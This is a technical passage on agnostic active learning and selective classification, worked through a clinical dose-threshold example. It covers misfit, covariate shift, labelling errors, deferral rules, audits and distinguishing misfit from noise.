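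An earlier label bound for agnostic noise had an extra factor, about nine for intervals when ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and whether it was necessary was left open. Hanneke's 2025 result settles this for small ε by showing that, in the worst case, learning under misfit takes about as many labels as learning under benign noise of the same size.

Milder noise requires fewer labels than misfit, though. Misfit alone can force the number of labels to grow as 1/ε², even for a class of only two rules, as Kääriäinen (2006) proved in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*. If every label's flip probability stays below some bound under one half and H contains the Bayes-optimal rule, about log(1/ε) labels are enough for any class with a finite star number. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that for this count to hold when H need not contain that rule, the class must also have a finite diameter, the measure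 that Ben-David and colleagues used for passive learning. Cutoffs have infinite diameter, so they lose the logarithmic count under some kinds of misfit, though they keep it in the noisy variant and in the original dose example.

Methods designed for label noise may not help when no hypothesis in the class is correct. The learner in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) abstains only on inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely. The clinician's answer about an overdose is never in doubt, so a learner with this property would not abstain on those questions. The paper has a separate extension for misspecified models.

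### An average over inputs and over runs

An error rate is an average over all inputs, so it only loosely limits the errors in any one group. A group's errors are part of the total, so if the group has probability p, its error rate is at most (ν + ε)/p. With ν + ε = 0.11, a group that makes up half of the inputs has an error rate of at most 0.22. For a group that makes up a tenth, the formula gives 1.1, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. The overdoses are such a group, and the best cutoff gets every one wrong. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent in a group that makes up 1 per cent of inputs, ν + ε would have to be 0.0005 or less.

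The error rate also counts every mistake equally. Suppose refusing an acceptable dose carries a penalty of 1 and approving an overdose carries a penalty of c. The average penalty is 0.1c for h*, the cutoff at 0.5. It is 0.4 for the cutoff at 1, whatever c is, because that rule refuses practically everything. Once c is above 4, refusing everything has a lower average penalty than using h*. At c = 100, the averages are 10 for h* and 0.4 for refusing everything, so a learner that meets its guarantee perfectly returns a rule with 25 times the average penalty of another rule in the same class. The run in which CAL deleted h* and ended near a cutoff of 1 would have found the rule with the lower penalty by accident. A user who knows the penalties should build them into the loss before learning starts, because they change which rule is best.

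The probability 1 − δ is taken over runs of the algorithm. With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may return a rule with an error rate above ν + ε, and nothing in the output identifies such a run. The expected error rate over runs is at most ν + ε + δ, which is 0.16 in the dose example. A smaller δ requires few extra labels.

### Deployment on different inputs

The guarantee applies to the distribution the learner drew its inputs from. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) gives the example of predicting health outcomes for a whole population from data on university affiliates, who are likely to be younger and have better access to health care.

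Let D be the sampled distribution and D′ the distribution in deployment. Suppose that the same input gets the same label in both, and that no set of inputs is more than w times as likely under D′ as under D. Let E be the set of inputs that g mislabels. Then

err′(g) = D′(E) ≤ w · D(E) = w · err(g) ≤ w(ν + ε),

where err′ is the error rate in deployment. For random labels, the same argument works if each input counts in proportion to the probability that g mislabels it.

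Suppose half of the deployed doses are spread evenly above 0.9 and the other half evenly below it. The range above 0.9 held a tenth of the sampled doses and now holds half, so w = 5. The bound for the best cutoff is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and since this cutoff approves every overdose, its error rate in deployment is exactly 0.5. For a rule within ε = 0.01 of the best, the bound is 0.55.

The change also affects which rule is best, because under misfit the best rule in the class depends on the distribution. The cutoff at 1 now errs only on the acceptable doses, which make up 22 per cent of deployed doses. A learner that came within 0.01 of the best rule on the sampled distribution is therefore about 0.28 worse than the best rule in deployment. In the noisy variant, the cutoff at 0.5 would remain the best rule, with the same error rate of 0.1, wherever the deployed doses fell.

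If H contains a perfect rule, the bound is wε, and the learner can make up for the shift by aiming for ε/w instead of ε. Pagnoni and colleagues prove that a class that is efficiently learnable in this sense remains so when the inputs shift, with the number of labels growing polynomially in w. Their proof doesn't extend to the case when H contains no perfect rule, because no choice of ε reduces the term wν.

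The factor w can also be large even when a shift is harmless. Suppose a pharmacy rounds every dose to the nearest hundredth, so the deployed doses are 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, all equally likely. Each of these values had probability zero under the uniform distribution, so w is infinite, although rounding hardly affects a cutoff.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a measure by Mansour and colleagues that avoids this problem. Their discrepancy distance, disc, looks at how often two rules in H disagree under each distribution, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of rules. For cutoffs and rounded doses it is at most 0.01. Users can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, which an active learner has in abundance. If h′ is the best rule in deployment and dist is the distance between two rules under the sampled distribution, then

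err′(g) ≤ dist(g, h*) + disc + err′(h′) + dist(h*, h′).

For g = h* and rounded doses, the bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.11, close to the true error rate of 0.1. For the shift towards overdoses, it is 0 + 0.4 + 0.22 + 0.5 = 1.12, which is useless. The last two terms are large because the best rule has moved from one end of the upper range to the other.

Where possible, the simplest remedy is to draw the unlabelled pool from the deployment distribution in the first place, which requires no extra labels.

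### When the answers differ from the intention

Balcan and colleagues define the error rate against the answers of a labelling oracle, which may be random. In practice the oracle is a person, who may misread the question, follow a rough guideline or get tired. Let s be the share of inputs on which the person's answer differs from what they intended. With two possible labels, g differs from the intention exactly when either g contradicts the answer or the answer is wrong, but not both. If m is again the share of inputs on which g differs from the intended concept, then

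m = err(g) + s − 2b,

where b is the share of inputs on which the answer is wrong and g contradicts it, so that g is right. Since b cannot be negative, m is at most ν + ε + s.

Suppose the question on the labelling form is whether a dose would be effective. The clinician answers yes to every dose from 0.5 up, but still considers doses above 0.9 dangerous. The cutoff at 0.5 fits every answer, so ν is zero and the learner can use the realizable version of the algorithm. Wherever the surviving hypotheses agree with each other, they will also agree with the clinician's answers, and the learner's error rate on these labels will approach zero. But it will still approve every overdose, as in the original example.

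| Case | err(h*) | s | b | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit missing from H | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One answer in ten flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Form asks the wrong question | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The rule with the lowest measured error rate is therefore one of the two that approve overdoses. More labels and richer classes do not help in this case because the answers contain no information about the upper limit, so someone has to notice that the question on the form is the wrong one.

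If the deployed inputs also shift, then by the argument in the previous section, g differs from the intended concept at a rate of at most w(ν + ε + s).

### The same limits apply to passive learning

A defender of agnostic active learning can reply that none of these limits comes from choosing which inputs to label. The passive learner in the dose example uses about 166,000 random labels and has the same error guarantee, ν + ε. It also ends up with a cutoff near 0.5, approves every overdose, and fails in the same way if the deployed doses change or the form contains the wrong question. No method that must output a rule from H can have an error rate below ν, because ν is defined as the lowest error rate in H.

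This reply is correct, and the active learner reaches the guarantee with far fewer labels. A user who finds ν + ε too weak has reason to examine the class, the question and the source of the inputs before the method for choosing queries. The user can also put the labeling effort saved toward a random sample to measure the output's error rate.

However, the two learners leave their users with different amounts of evidence of misfit. The passive learner's 166,000 labels include about 16,600 overdoses, all of which contradict the rule it returns. The active learner sees about 115 overdoses in its first round and none afterwards, which is still enough to reveal misfit on a tenth of all inputs if someone checks. If the clinician rejected only the top thousandth of doses, the passive sample would contain about 166 of them and the active learner's first round about one.

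## Deferring to a person where the surviving rules disagree

A-squared uses disagreement among the surviving rules to choose which labels to request during training. After training, a learner can also use this disagreement to choose which new cases to answer. If all the surviving rules give a case the same label, the learner answers with that label. Otherwise, it defers the case to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option.

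Two numbers describe how well such a learner does. Its coverage is the probability that it answers a random input. Its error among answered cases is

Pr[the learner answers and is wrong] / coverage.

A learner that answers 80 cases out of 100 and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent on the cases it answers. Neither number means much alone, since a learner that defers every case makes no mistakes.

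### Unanimous answers when one rule is perfect

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this deferral rule for classes that contain a perfect rule. The learner receives m random labelled examples, keeps every rule that fits all of them, and answers only when these rules are unanimous. As with CAL, the perfect rule always survives and unanimous answers match it, so the error among answered cases is zero. This holds for every sample, with no failure probability δ, though an unlucky sample can lower the coverage.

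Suppose a perfect cutoff exists, the highest dose the clinician has rejected is 0.47, and the lowest dose accepted is 0.52. The surviving cutoffs all lie between these two doses, so the learner rejects everything up to 0.47, accepts everything from 0.52, and defers the rest, which gives a coverage of 0.95.

No other method that guarantees zero error can answer more cases. If a method accepts a dose of 0.5 in this example, it could be wrong, because a cutoff at 0.51 rejects that dose, fits every label so far, and could be the perfect rule. The same argument works for any class and any input on which two survivors differ. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the usual deferral rule, which defers when a model's confidence score falls below a threshold, is therefore not the best one.

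For a finite class, they prove that the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 101 cutoffs, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 labels, this bound is 0.927. It contains the number of rules itself, while the corresponding bound on the error of a single fitted rule contains only the logarithm of that number. Unanimity is harder to reach because a single surviving rule that disagrees with the rest is enough to cause a deferral. Suppose, for example, that each of n rules accepts exactly one of n inputs, a different one for each rule. Any two rules differ on only two inputs, so a fitted rule is nearly right from the start if the inputs are equally likely. But each "no" eliminates only one rule, and until the learner finds the accepted input, it must defer every input it has not seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener use such a class to show that their bound is in general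 the best possible up to constants. Cutoffs do much better than the bound because the gap between the nearest labelled doses on either side of the perfect cutoff averages only about 2/m.

For infinite classes there may be no coverage at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with straight lines in the plane, where the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other and the perfect line passes between them. The surviving lines agree on "positive" only inside the polygon whose corners are the positive examples. A polygon with its corners on an arc touches the arc nowhere else, so a new point on the arc almost never falls inside it. The learner therefore defers practically every new input, however many labels it has, although almost any surviving line would label nearly all of them correctly.

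The learner can decide whether to defer without listing the surviving rules. For linear separators, it adds the new input to its examples, first with a positive label and then with a negative one instead, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the positives from the negatives. If a line can do so in both cases, two surviving rules disagree about the input and the learner defers. Standard programs can run both checks quickly.

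### Why deferral and label savings go together

CAL requests a label exactly when a deferring learner with the same surviving rules would pass the case to a person. The chance that CAL requests the next label therefore equals the current deferral rate. For cutoffs on a line, this rate is about 2/m after m inputs. Adding up the rates over a million inputs gives an expected total of fewer than 30 labels.

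El-Yaniv and Wiener also introduced a measure of how quickly deferral declines, the size of the version space compression set. This set is the smallest group of labelled examples that leaves the same survivors as the whole sample. For cutoffs, it contains two examples, the highest rejected dose and the lowest accepted one. For intervals, once the learner has seen some accepted doses, it contains four examples, two at each end. If every label so far is "no", however, the compression set is the whole sample, because each example rules out a tiny interval around it that the others allow.

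Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the deferral rate is at most

( 10 n̂ ln(em/n̂) + 4 ln(2/δ) ) / m,

where n̂ is the size of the compression set and e is the base of natural logarithms. With n̂ = 2, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 labels, this is about 0.02. The learner can compute n̂ from its own sample, so it can bound its coverage without knowing the distribution of inputs.

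The same number also bounds how many labels active learning needs. Wiener and colleagues show that CAL always requests at least n̂ labels and, with high probability, at most the largest n̂ reached during the run, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that n̂ and the disagreement coefficient θ differ by at most about a factor of the VC dimension d, again up to logarithmic factors. So if disagreement saves many labels on a problem, a learner trained on a random sample will also soon answer nearly everything.

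### Matching the best rule when none is perfect

If no rule in H is perfect, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2011) replaced zero error with the weaker aim of doing as well as h* on the cases the learner answers. They called such a learner "weakly optimal". Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) extended the work in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*. Their aim was for the learner to give the same label as h* on every case it answers, with high probability.

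The construction has three steps.

1. Find the rule ĥ that makes the fewest mistakes on m random labelled examples.
2. Keep every rule whose observed error rate is within 2σ of ĥ's, where σ bounds the difference between observed and true error rates for all rules at once.
3. Answer an input if all the kept rules agree about it, and defer otherwise.

The width 2σ is just enough to keep h*. The observed error rate of h* is at most ν + σ. Since ν is the lowest true error rate in H, it is no more than the true error rate of ĥ, which is at most σ above ĥ's observed rate. The observed error rate of h* is therefore at most 2σ above that of ĥ, so step 2 keeps h*. When all the kept rules agree on a label, it is therefore the label h* gives.

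A-squared's first round keeps the same rules if the half-width replaces σ, because it deletes every rule whose observed error rate is more than two half-widths above the lowest. The dose example after round one therefore also illustrates this kind of deferral.

For coverage to approach 1, the kept rules have to close in on h*, and two conditions together ensure that they do. The first is the Tsybakov condition from the section on label counts, which Wiener and El-Yaniv call the Bernstein condition and write the other way round:

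Pr[h(X) ≠ h*(X)] ≤ b · (err(h) − ν)^β.

Here b is a constant and β = 1/κ. The second condition limits θ. The guaranteed coverage is then

1 − b · θ · (4σ)^β.

In the dose example, β = 1, θ = 2 and b = 5/3. The value of b comes from the cutoff at 1, which differs from the best cutoff on half of all doses and has an error rate 0.3 higher. If σ = 0.01, the learner answers at least 87 per cent of doses. As the sample grows, σ falls roughly as √(ln m / m) and the coverage goes to 1. The coverage still approaches 1 if θ has no finite limit but grows slowly as the distance shrinks. Under the Bernstein condition, Wiener and El-Yaniv prove fast rates for linear rules when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, and for rectangles when the features are independent.

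Neither condition requires H to contain the intended concept. In Wiener and El-Yaniv's diagram, the concept lies outside the class and h* is the nearest point inside. This makes the result unusually general, but a learner that matches h* can be far from correct, as it is for overdoses. As coverage approaches 1, the learner's predictions approach those of h* and its error rate approaches ν.

### Why the dose learner's answers get worse

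After the first round of the dose example, the surviving cutoffs can run from 0.26 to 0.74. The learner defers doses in that range and answers the rest, so its coverage is 0.52. It rejects every dose below 0.26, which is correct. It accepts every dose above 0.74, which is correct up to 0.9 and wrong for the overdoses beyond. All its errors are among the answered cases, so the error there is

0.1 / 0.52 ≈ 0.19.

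The cutoff at 0.5 has an error rate of 10 per cent when applied to every case. With deferral, the error rate among the answered cases is nearly twice that.

Of 100 typical doses, the clinician now answers 48, and the learner answers 52 and approves 10 overdoses. The best cutoff without deferral approves the same 10 overdoses and requires no work from the clinician. Deferring 48 doses at random would be better than the learner's choice of doses to defer, since about 5 of the 10 overdoses would reach the clinician.

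This happens because the learner defers the wrong cases. Between 0.26 and 0.74, the best cutoff gets every dose right, and the surviving rules disagree only because the learner has too few labels to locate it. Above 0.9, the best cutoff is always wrong, but the surviving rules agree because none of them can accept a moderate dose and reject a high one.

The split used in the proof of A-squared shows when deferral helps. Let Δ be the probability of the disagreement region and e(h*) the error rate of h* inside it. The error rate of h* in the agreement region, which is the learner's error among answered cases, is

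f(h*) = ( ν − Δ · e(h*) ) / (1 − Δ).

This is lower than ν exactly when e(h*) is higher than ν. Deferral therefore improves on h* only if h* has a higher error rate where the survivors disagree than it does overall. In the dose example e(h*) is zero, the worst possible value for deferral.

The other two dose problems have the same ν but give different results. If a tenth of all answers are flipped at random, h* contradicts a tenth of the labels in every region, and the measured error among answered cases stays at 10 per cent whatever the learner defers. If instead the clinician's answers are coin flips between 0.4 and 0.6 and reliable elsewhere, every cutoff in that range is equally good and all of them survive. The learner defers the whole range, so Δ = 0.2 and e(h*) = 0.5, and the error among answered cases falls from 10 per cent to zero. The Bernstein condition fails in this problem and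 coverage never rises above 0.8, so the learner does best where the guaranteed coverage is lowest. The benefit is real only if the deferred doses go to someone who knows more than the original clinician, whose answers in that range would again be coin flips.

Deferral can also catch some kinds of misfit. Suppose the clinician accepts every dose from 0.5 up except those between 0.55 and 0.6. No cutoff can express this gap. The cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.6 each have an error rate of 0.05, the lowest in the class, so both survive. The learner defers every dose between them, which includes every dose that either cutoff gets wrong. In general, the learner defers an input that h* gets wrong only if another surviving rule gets it right. A rule can survive only if it is nearly as accurate as h* overall. If the clinician instead accepts only doses from 0.5 to 0.9, h* is the cutoff at 0.5, which wrongly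 accepts a dose of 0.95. The most accurate rule that rejects this dose is the cutoff at 1, which rejects practically everything. Its error rate is 0.4, so the learner eliminates it after a moderate number of labels.

Deferral also prevents some errors. After round one, a learner without deferral has to choose a survivor, which in the worst case has an error rate of 0.34. With deferral, the learner itself errs on 0.1 of all cases, whichever survivor it uses. Deferral protects the user from a poor rule chosen for lack of labels, but not from a mistake that every survivor makes.

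### How coverage and error change together

Users often want to set the coverage themselves, for example by deferring more cases when mistakes are expensive. The 2011 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener gives a way to do this. For each input x, the learner refits its rule with x forced to take the opposite label. The disbelief index of x is the resulting increase in the observed error rate:

D(x) = (lowest observed error rate among rules that give x the opposite label) − (lowest observed error rate in H).

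If D(x) is small, the learner can change its answer about x with little increase in training error, so it should defer. The rule in the previous sections defers exactly when D(x) is at most 2σ, but a user can choose any threshold. D(x) is computed with the same forced refit as in the 2010 active learning method of Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, which requests labels where the increase in error is small.

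In the dose example, suppose observed error rates equal true ones. For a dose of 0.52, the learner only has to move its cutoff slightly, so D is 0.02. For any dose above 0.8, the rule with the lowest error that rejects it is the cutoff at 1, so D is 0.3. For doses below 0.2, D is even higher, up to 0.5. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls.

| Threshold on D | Doses deferred | Coverage | Error among answered cases |
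|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 0.24 (after round one) | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 0.08 (after round two) | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.84 | 12% |
| 0.02 (after round three) | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.96 | 10.4% |
| No deferral | None | 1 | 10% |

Lowering the coverage for safety (reading the table from the bottom up) first raises the error from 10 to 24 per cent. The error drops to zero only when the learner no longer answers for any high dose, including the acceptable ones between 0.8 and 0.9.

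Moving down the table corresponds to adding labels, since 2σ shrinks as the sample grows. With Hoeffding bounds for the 101 cutoffs, the cutoff at 1 typically survives until the learner has about 185 random labels. Until then, the learner passes every overdose to the clinician, but only because it has too few labels to exclude a rule that rejects nearly everything. After that, the misfit leads it to approve overdoses, and no later label changes this.

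Results on real data can be much better. El-Yaniv and Wiener tested the disbelief index on six standard medical datasets, using linear support vector machines, which place a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. They trained on 100 cases, tested on 200 others, and averaged the results over 500 random splits. They compared the index with the usual method, which defers the cases nearest to the boundary. The disbelief index gave clearly lower error on five datasets, and there was no significant difference on the hepatitis dataset. On the Pima diabetes data, error with the usual method never fell below 8 per cent, while error with the disbelief index fell steadily to zero as coverage fell.

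Those curves suggest that in these datasets the near-best linear rules mostly disagreed about the cases the fitted rule got wrong. They do not show how common the opposite pattern is. The experiments also relied on an approximation, because finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is too hard. To force a label, El-Yaniv and Wiener added the case to the training data with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. The index was noisy, so they computed it on 11 resampled training sets and took the median. This made the method considerably slower than measuring the distance to the boundary.

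### Deferral at a fixed price

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy call the requirement that every answer match h* restrictive, and say that it is not always desirable on inputs where h* differs from the Bayes-optimal rule, as it does on every overdose. They drop it and use the fixed penalty described earlier, which Chow analysed in 1970. The penalty for each deferral is 1/2 − p, slightly less than the expected penalty for a coin-flip guess. For p = 0.01, it is 0.49.

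Counting each deferral as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess, removes the part of agnostic learning that needs the most labels. Suppose there is only one possible input, and the clinician accepts it with a probability of either 0.49 or 0.51. A learner that must answer needs roughly 6,800 labels to find out, with 95 per cent confidence, which answer is more common, and choosing that answer still gives an error rate of 0.49. A learner that defers is also scored at 0.49, and needs no labels.

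Their algorithm applies the same idea to a whole class. It buys labels in the disagreement region and deletes rules in the usual way, but after each round it also checks how far apart the survivors are. If two of them are far apart, it considers a "mid-point" rule, which answers where the two agree and defers where they differ. Wherever two rules give different labels, exactly one of them is right. If they differ on a share s of inputs, their average error rate on those inputs is therefore one half, and the mid-point rule costs

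( err(h) + err(h′) ) / 2 − p · s.

If the two error rates are nearly equal and s is large enough, this is less than either. The learner can then stop, because it has already done better than h*. If no two surviving rules are far apart and θ is bounded, the disagreement region is small and the learner needs few further labels. In both cases, the exponential saving comes from avoiding the long final phase in which the number of labels grows as 1/ε².

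On the coin-flip problem, the cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.6 each have an error rate of 0.1, and they disagree on a fifth of all doses. Their mid-point rule defers exactly the doses for which the answers are random, and it has a loss of 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.098.

This algorithm cannot construct the lower-loss rule described earlier, which defers only the overdoses (doses above 0.9). To defer them while still accepting doses from 0.5 to 0.9, the learner would need two cutoffs that disagree only above 0.9 and both accept the doses just below it, and no such pair exists. The cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 disagree about overdoses, but also about every acceptable dose, so their mid-point rule has a loss of 0.25 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.245, compared with 0.1 for the plain cutoff at 0.5.

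With such a heavy penalty for deferring, a learner should not defer often when the labels are fairly reliable. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that their learner defers rarely in this setting, provided H contains the Bayes-optimal rule. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random and ε = 0.01, it defers at most 5 per cent of cases.

### Deferring only when labels are nearly random

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm has to search through surviving rules, which is usually too slow. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, by Zhu and Robert Nowak, avoids this by replacing the rules with functions that estimate the probability of a positive label for each input. The learner keeps the functions whose squared error on the labels so far is close to the lowest, and finds the highest and lowest estimates they give for each input. It can approximate these limits with a modest number of weighted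 regressions, which are easy to run for linear functions.

Let γ be the discount on deferral, called p above. With γ = 0.01, the learner treats each input in one of three ways during training.

- If all the estimates lie between 0.49 and 0.51, it defers and buys no label.
- If they all lie on the same side of one half, it answers and buys no label.
- Otherwise, it buys the label.

The learner answers "no" when its surviving functions' estimates for an input range from 0.3 to 0.45, but requests a label when they range from 0.4 to 0.7. After training, it answers inputs of the second kind too, using the function that fits best. It therefore answers some inputs on which the surviving functions disagree, contrary to the unanimity rule.

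Zhu and Nowak call this behaviour "proper abstention". As long as the function giving the true probabilities survives, the learner defers only inputs whose true probability is within γ of one half. In the problem with one answer in ten flipped, that probability is always 0.1 or 0.9, so the learner never defers, whereas the mid-point method may defer up to 5 per cent of cases. They present this as an advantage because the learner does not send people easy cases. For linear functions, the number of labels still grows only with powers of log(1/ε) for any distribution of inputs.

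An overdose counts as an easy case by this standard, so it would not be deferred to a person. The main theorem also assumes that the class contains the true probabilities, which rules out the misfit in the dose example.

An extension allows the class to be slightly wrong. It assumes that some function in the class is within κ of the true probability at every input, and its error guarantee applies only if κ is at most ε. This condition is strict, as the class of functions that never decrease as the dose rises, the natural counterpart of the cutoffs, shows. The true probability of acceptance is 1 at a dose of 0.7 and 0 at a dose of 0.95. A function that never decreases must be at least as high at 0.95 as at 0.7, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of them. κ is therefore at least 0.5, and the guarantee does not apply for any useful ε. An average error of 0.1 does not help, because the condition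 has to hold at every input. Zhu and Nowak note that Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's guarantee needs no such assumption, though their algorithm is inefficient, and leave open whether one method could be computationally efficient and also tolerate larger misfit.

Zhu's dissertation, defended in 2023 and available online since December 2025, includes this work as a chapter, with a section on misspecified models. The dissertation's abstract describes a mechanism that lets the learner "defer uncertain predictions at a controlled cost". In this work, a case is uncertain when people's answers to it are split almost evenly. A user who reads that phrase might expect the learner to defer any case that its class of rules cannot handle, including overdoses.

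## Testing whether the class is missing the intended concept

A-squared stops requesting labels wherever its surviving rules agree, so its later data contain no evidence of the mistakes they share. In the dose example, these mistakes are the overdoses. To find them, a user has to request some labels that the algorithm would not. If those labels contradict the rules, the user must then work out whether the cause is misfit or noise and, if it is misfit, which rules to add to H.

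### Auditing the agreement region

At the end of the dose run, the surviving cutoffs lie between 0.48 and 0.52. To audit them, the user draws doses at random from the pool, skips those in that range, and asks the clinician to label n of the rest. Let p be the share of the agreement region where the clinician's answer contradicts the survivors. One label misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent labels all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one contradiction is therefore

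1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This reaches 95 per cent when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p.

| Share of audited inputs that the rules get wrong | Labels for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

Overdoses make up about a tenth of the agreement region, so the audit needs only 29 labels, less than 1 per cent of the 3,462 that the run has already used. If the clinician rejected only the top ten-thousandth of doses, the audit would need nearly nine times as many labels as the run.

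The same formula bounds the error rate when an audit finds no contradictions. If p were above 3/n, an audit of n labels would find a contradiction more than 95 per cent of the time. Finding none in 300 labels therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that p is at most about 0.01. The agreement region holds 96 per cent of doses, so even if the final rule were wrong about every dose in the disagreement region, its error rate would be at most 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04, or about 0.05.

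One audit covers all the surviving hypotheses, because they give the same labels throughout the agreement region. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023) point out in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* that estimating all their error rates there is only as hard as estimating the bias of one coin. The number of labels needed therefore doesn't depend on the VC dimension.

The audit must use new labels on randomly chosen doses. The labels from A-squared's first round also cover the whole range of doses, and checking the final rule against these 1,154 labels requires no new ones. Any contradictions are a useful warning. Finding none is much weaker evidence than a clean audit, because the learner used those labels to choose the rule, and a flexible class may contain a rule that fits them all but is still often wrong elsewhere.

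### Finding a good rule and verifying it

Choosing a good rule can take fewer labels than measuring its error rate, as Balcan and colleagues noticed in 2006. The earlier figure of 18,400 labels is enough to measure one dose rule's error rate to within 0.01, whatever that rate is. For a rate near 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500 labels, which is still as many as the whole run used, while detecting that something is wrong takes only 29.

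*The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, 2008) defines two label counts. For the "verifiable" count, the learner must output a rule and an upper bound on the rule's error rate, computed from the labels it has seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound must be correct and no greater than ε. For the "true" count, the rule's error rate must be at most ε with the same probability, but the learner doesn't have to show this.

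Their example uses intervals on a line with uniform inputs. The learner queries random points until it finds a positive one, then runs a binary search on each side of it. It always outputs the smallest interval containing all the positive points seen so far. If the true interval has width 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the learner needs about 10 labels to find a positive point and about 20 more to locate the two ends.

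Now suppose that the true interval is empty. Before requesting any labels, the learner already outputs the correct answer, "everything is negative". To verify this, it has to rule out every interval of width 0.001, which takes about 1,000 labels even if it spaces them evenly. Until then, it can't distinguish an empty interval from a narrow one it hasn't found.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman prove that for any class of finite VC dimension and any distribution of inputs, the true count grows more slowly than 1/ε. For passive learning, the two counts are often the same up to a constant. This slower growth in the true count is of limited use to someone who has to know when to stop, because it can depend on unknown features of the correct rule, such as the width of the interval.

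These results assume that the class H contains a rule that makes no errors. When it doesn't, disagreement can't reduce the number of labels the audit requires, because the remaining hypotheses all agree on the inputs that the user needs to check.

### Telling misfit from noise

Suppose the audit finds three doses on which the clinician contradicts the surviving rules. The next step that takes the least effort is to ask about those doses again. If the contradictions come from misfit, as in the original example, every repeat answer will be the same. If they come from random slips, each with probability 0.1, a repeat answer will contradict the rules again one time in ten, and all three repeats will do so one time in a thousand.

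Repeat labels also help the user estimate how much of a rule's error rate is misfit. The earlier formula for this requires q, the probability that an answer is flipped at random. Two independent answers to the same question differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the user can estimate q from a random sample of inputs labelled twice. Suppose the rule's error rate is 0.1 and the clinician labels 200 doses twice. If 36 pairs differ, q is about 0.1 and there is no misfit. If 19 pairs differ, q is about 0.05 and the misfit is about 0.056. If none differ, the whole 0.1 is probably misfit.

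This works only if the labeling errors are independent. A clinician who has misread a guideline will give the same wrong label each time, so a second clinician should provide at least some of the repeat labels.

The location of the contradictions is further evidence. Under misfit they all lie above 0.9, while random slips fall anywhere. If k slips are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, the chance that they all lie within some stretch of width w is

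kw^(k−1) − (k − 1)w^k.

For w = 0.1, this probability is about 3 per cent for three slips and 0.4 per cent for four. The formula accounts for the user choosing the stretch after seeing the data. With many features, a few errors will always have something in common, so it is safer to look for a pattern in one half of the audit and test it on the other.

The two checks can give different results. If a coin toss had fixed the answer for each dose, as in an earlier example, repeats would confirm each contradiction, but the contradictions would be scattered.

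| Repeat answers | Location of errors | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the contradiction | Clustered | H lacks a rule of the right shape | Enlarge H |
| Confirm the contradiction | Scattered | The answers depend on something the inputs leave out, or follow a very irregular rule | Record more about each case |
| Usually reverse it | Scattered | Random slips | Take the majority of several answers |
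| Split about evenly | Clustered | The cases are hard to judge | Consult someone with more expertise |

### Enlarging the class

The dose errors persist and all lie at the top of the range, which suggests adding an upper limit. As calculated earlier, replacing cutoffs with intervals reduces ν to zero and the label bound from about 1,090 to 134.

The actual number of extra labels can be much smaller. For example, if the user knows the clinician accepts 0.7 and rejects 0.95, binary search finds the upper limit to within 0.01 with five more labels.

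Enlarging H to include intervals also changes which doses the learner queries. Intervals with different upper limits disagree about high doses, so these return to the disagreement region. Suppose that only the top ten-thousandth of doses are overdoses. A random audit needs about 30,000 labels to find one. A learner that considers intervals, given that 0.7 is acceptable, can search upwards and reach an overdose in 12 labels if the pool contains doses that high. This search works only because the user guessed what kind of rule was missing, whereas the audit requires no guess. If the clinician had instead rejected a narrow band of doses around 0.3, adding intervals would not have helped.

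After changing H, the user may want to reuse the old labels, but they are a biased sample because the learner chose them to compare cutoffs. In the main dose run, it took 1,154 labels from the whole range, another 1,154 between 0.26 and 0.74, and another 1,154 between 0.42 and 0.58.

| Rule | True error rate | Mistakes among the 3,462 labels | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every dose from 0.5 up | 0.10 | about 115 | 0.10 |
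| Accept doses from 0.52 to 0.9 | 0.02 | about 215 | 0.02 |

The second rule is five times as accurate but makes nearly twice as many mistakes on the stored labels. Its errors are at doses between 0.5 and 0.52, where the learner sampled about nine times as densely as it did above 0.9. Weighting each label by one over the sampling density corrects the ranking, but only because the first round covered every dose. Labels from the later rounds alone provide no information about overdoses, however they are weighted. Beygelzimer and colleagues cited this difficulty with reusing labels as one reason for designing the 2010 method.

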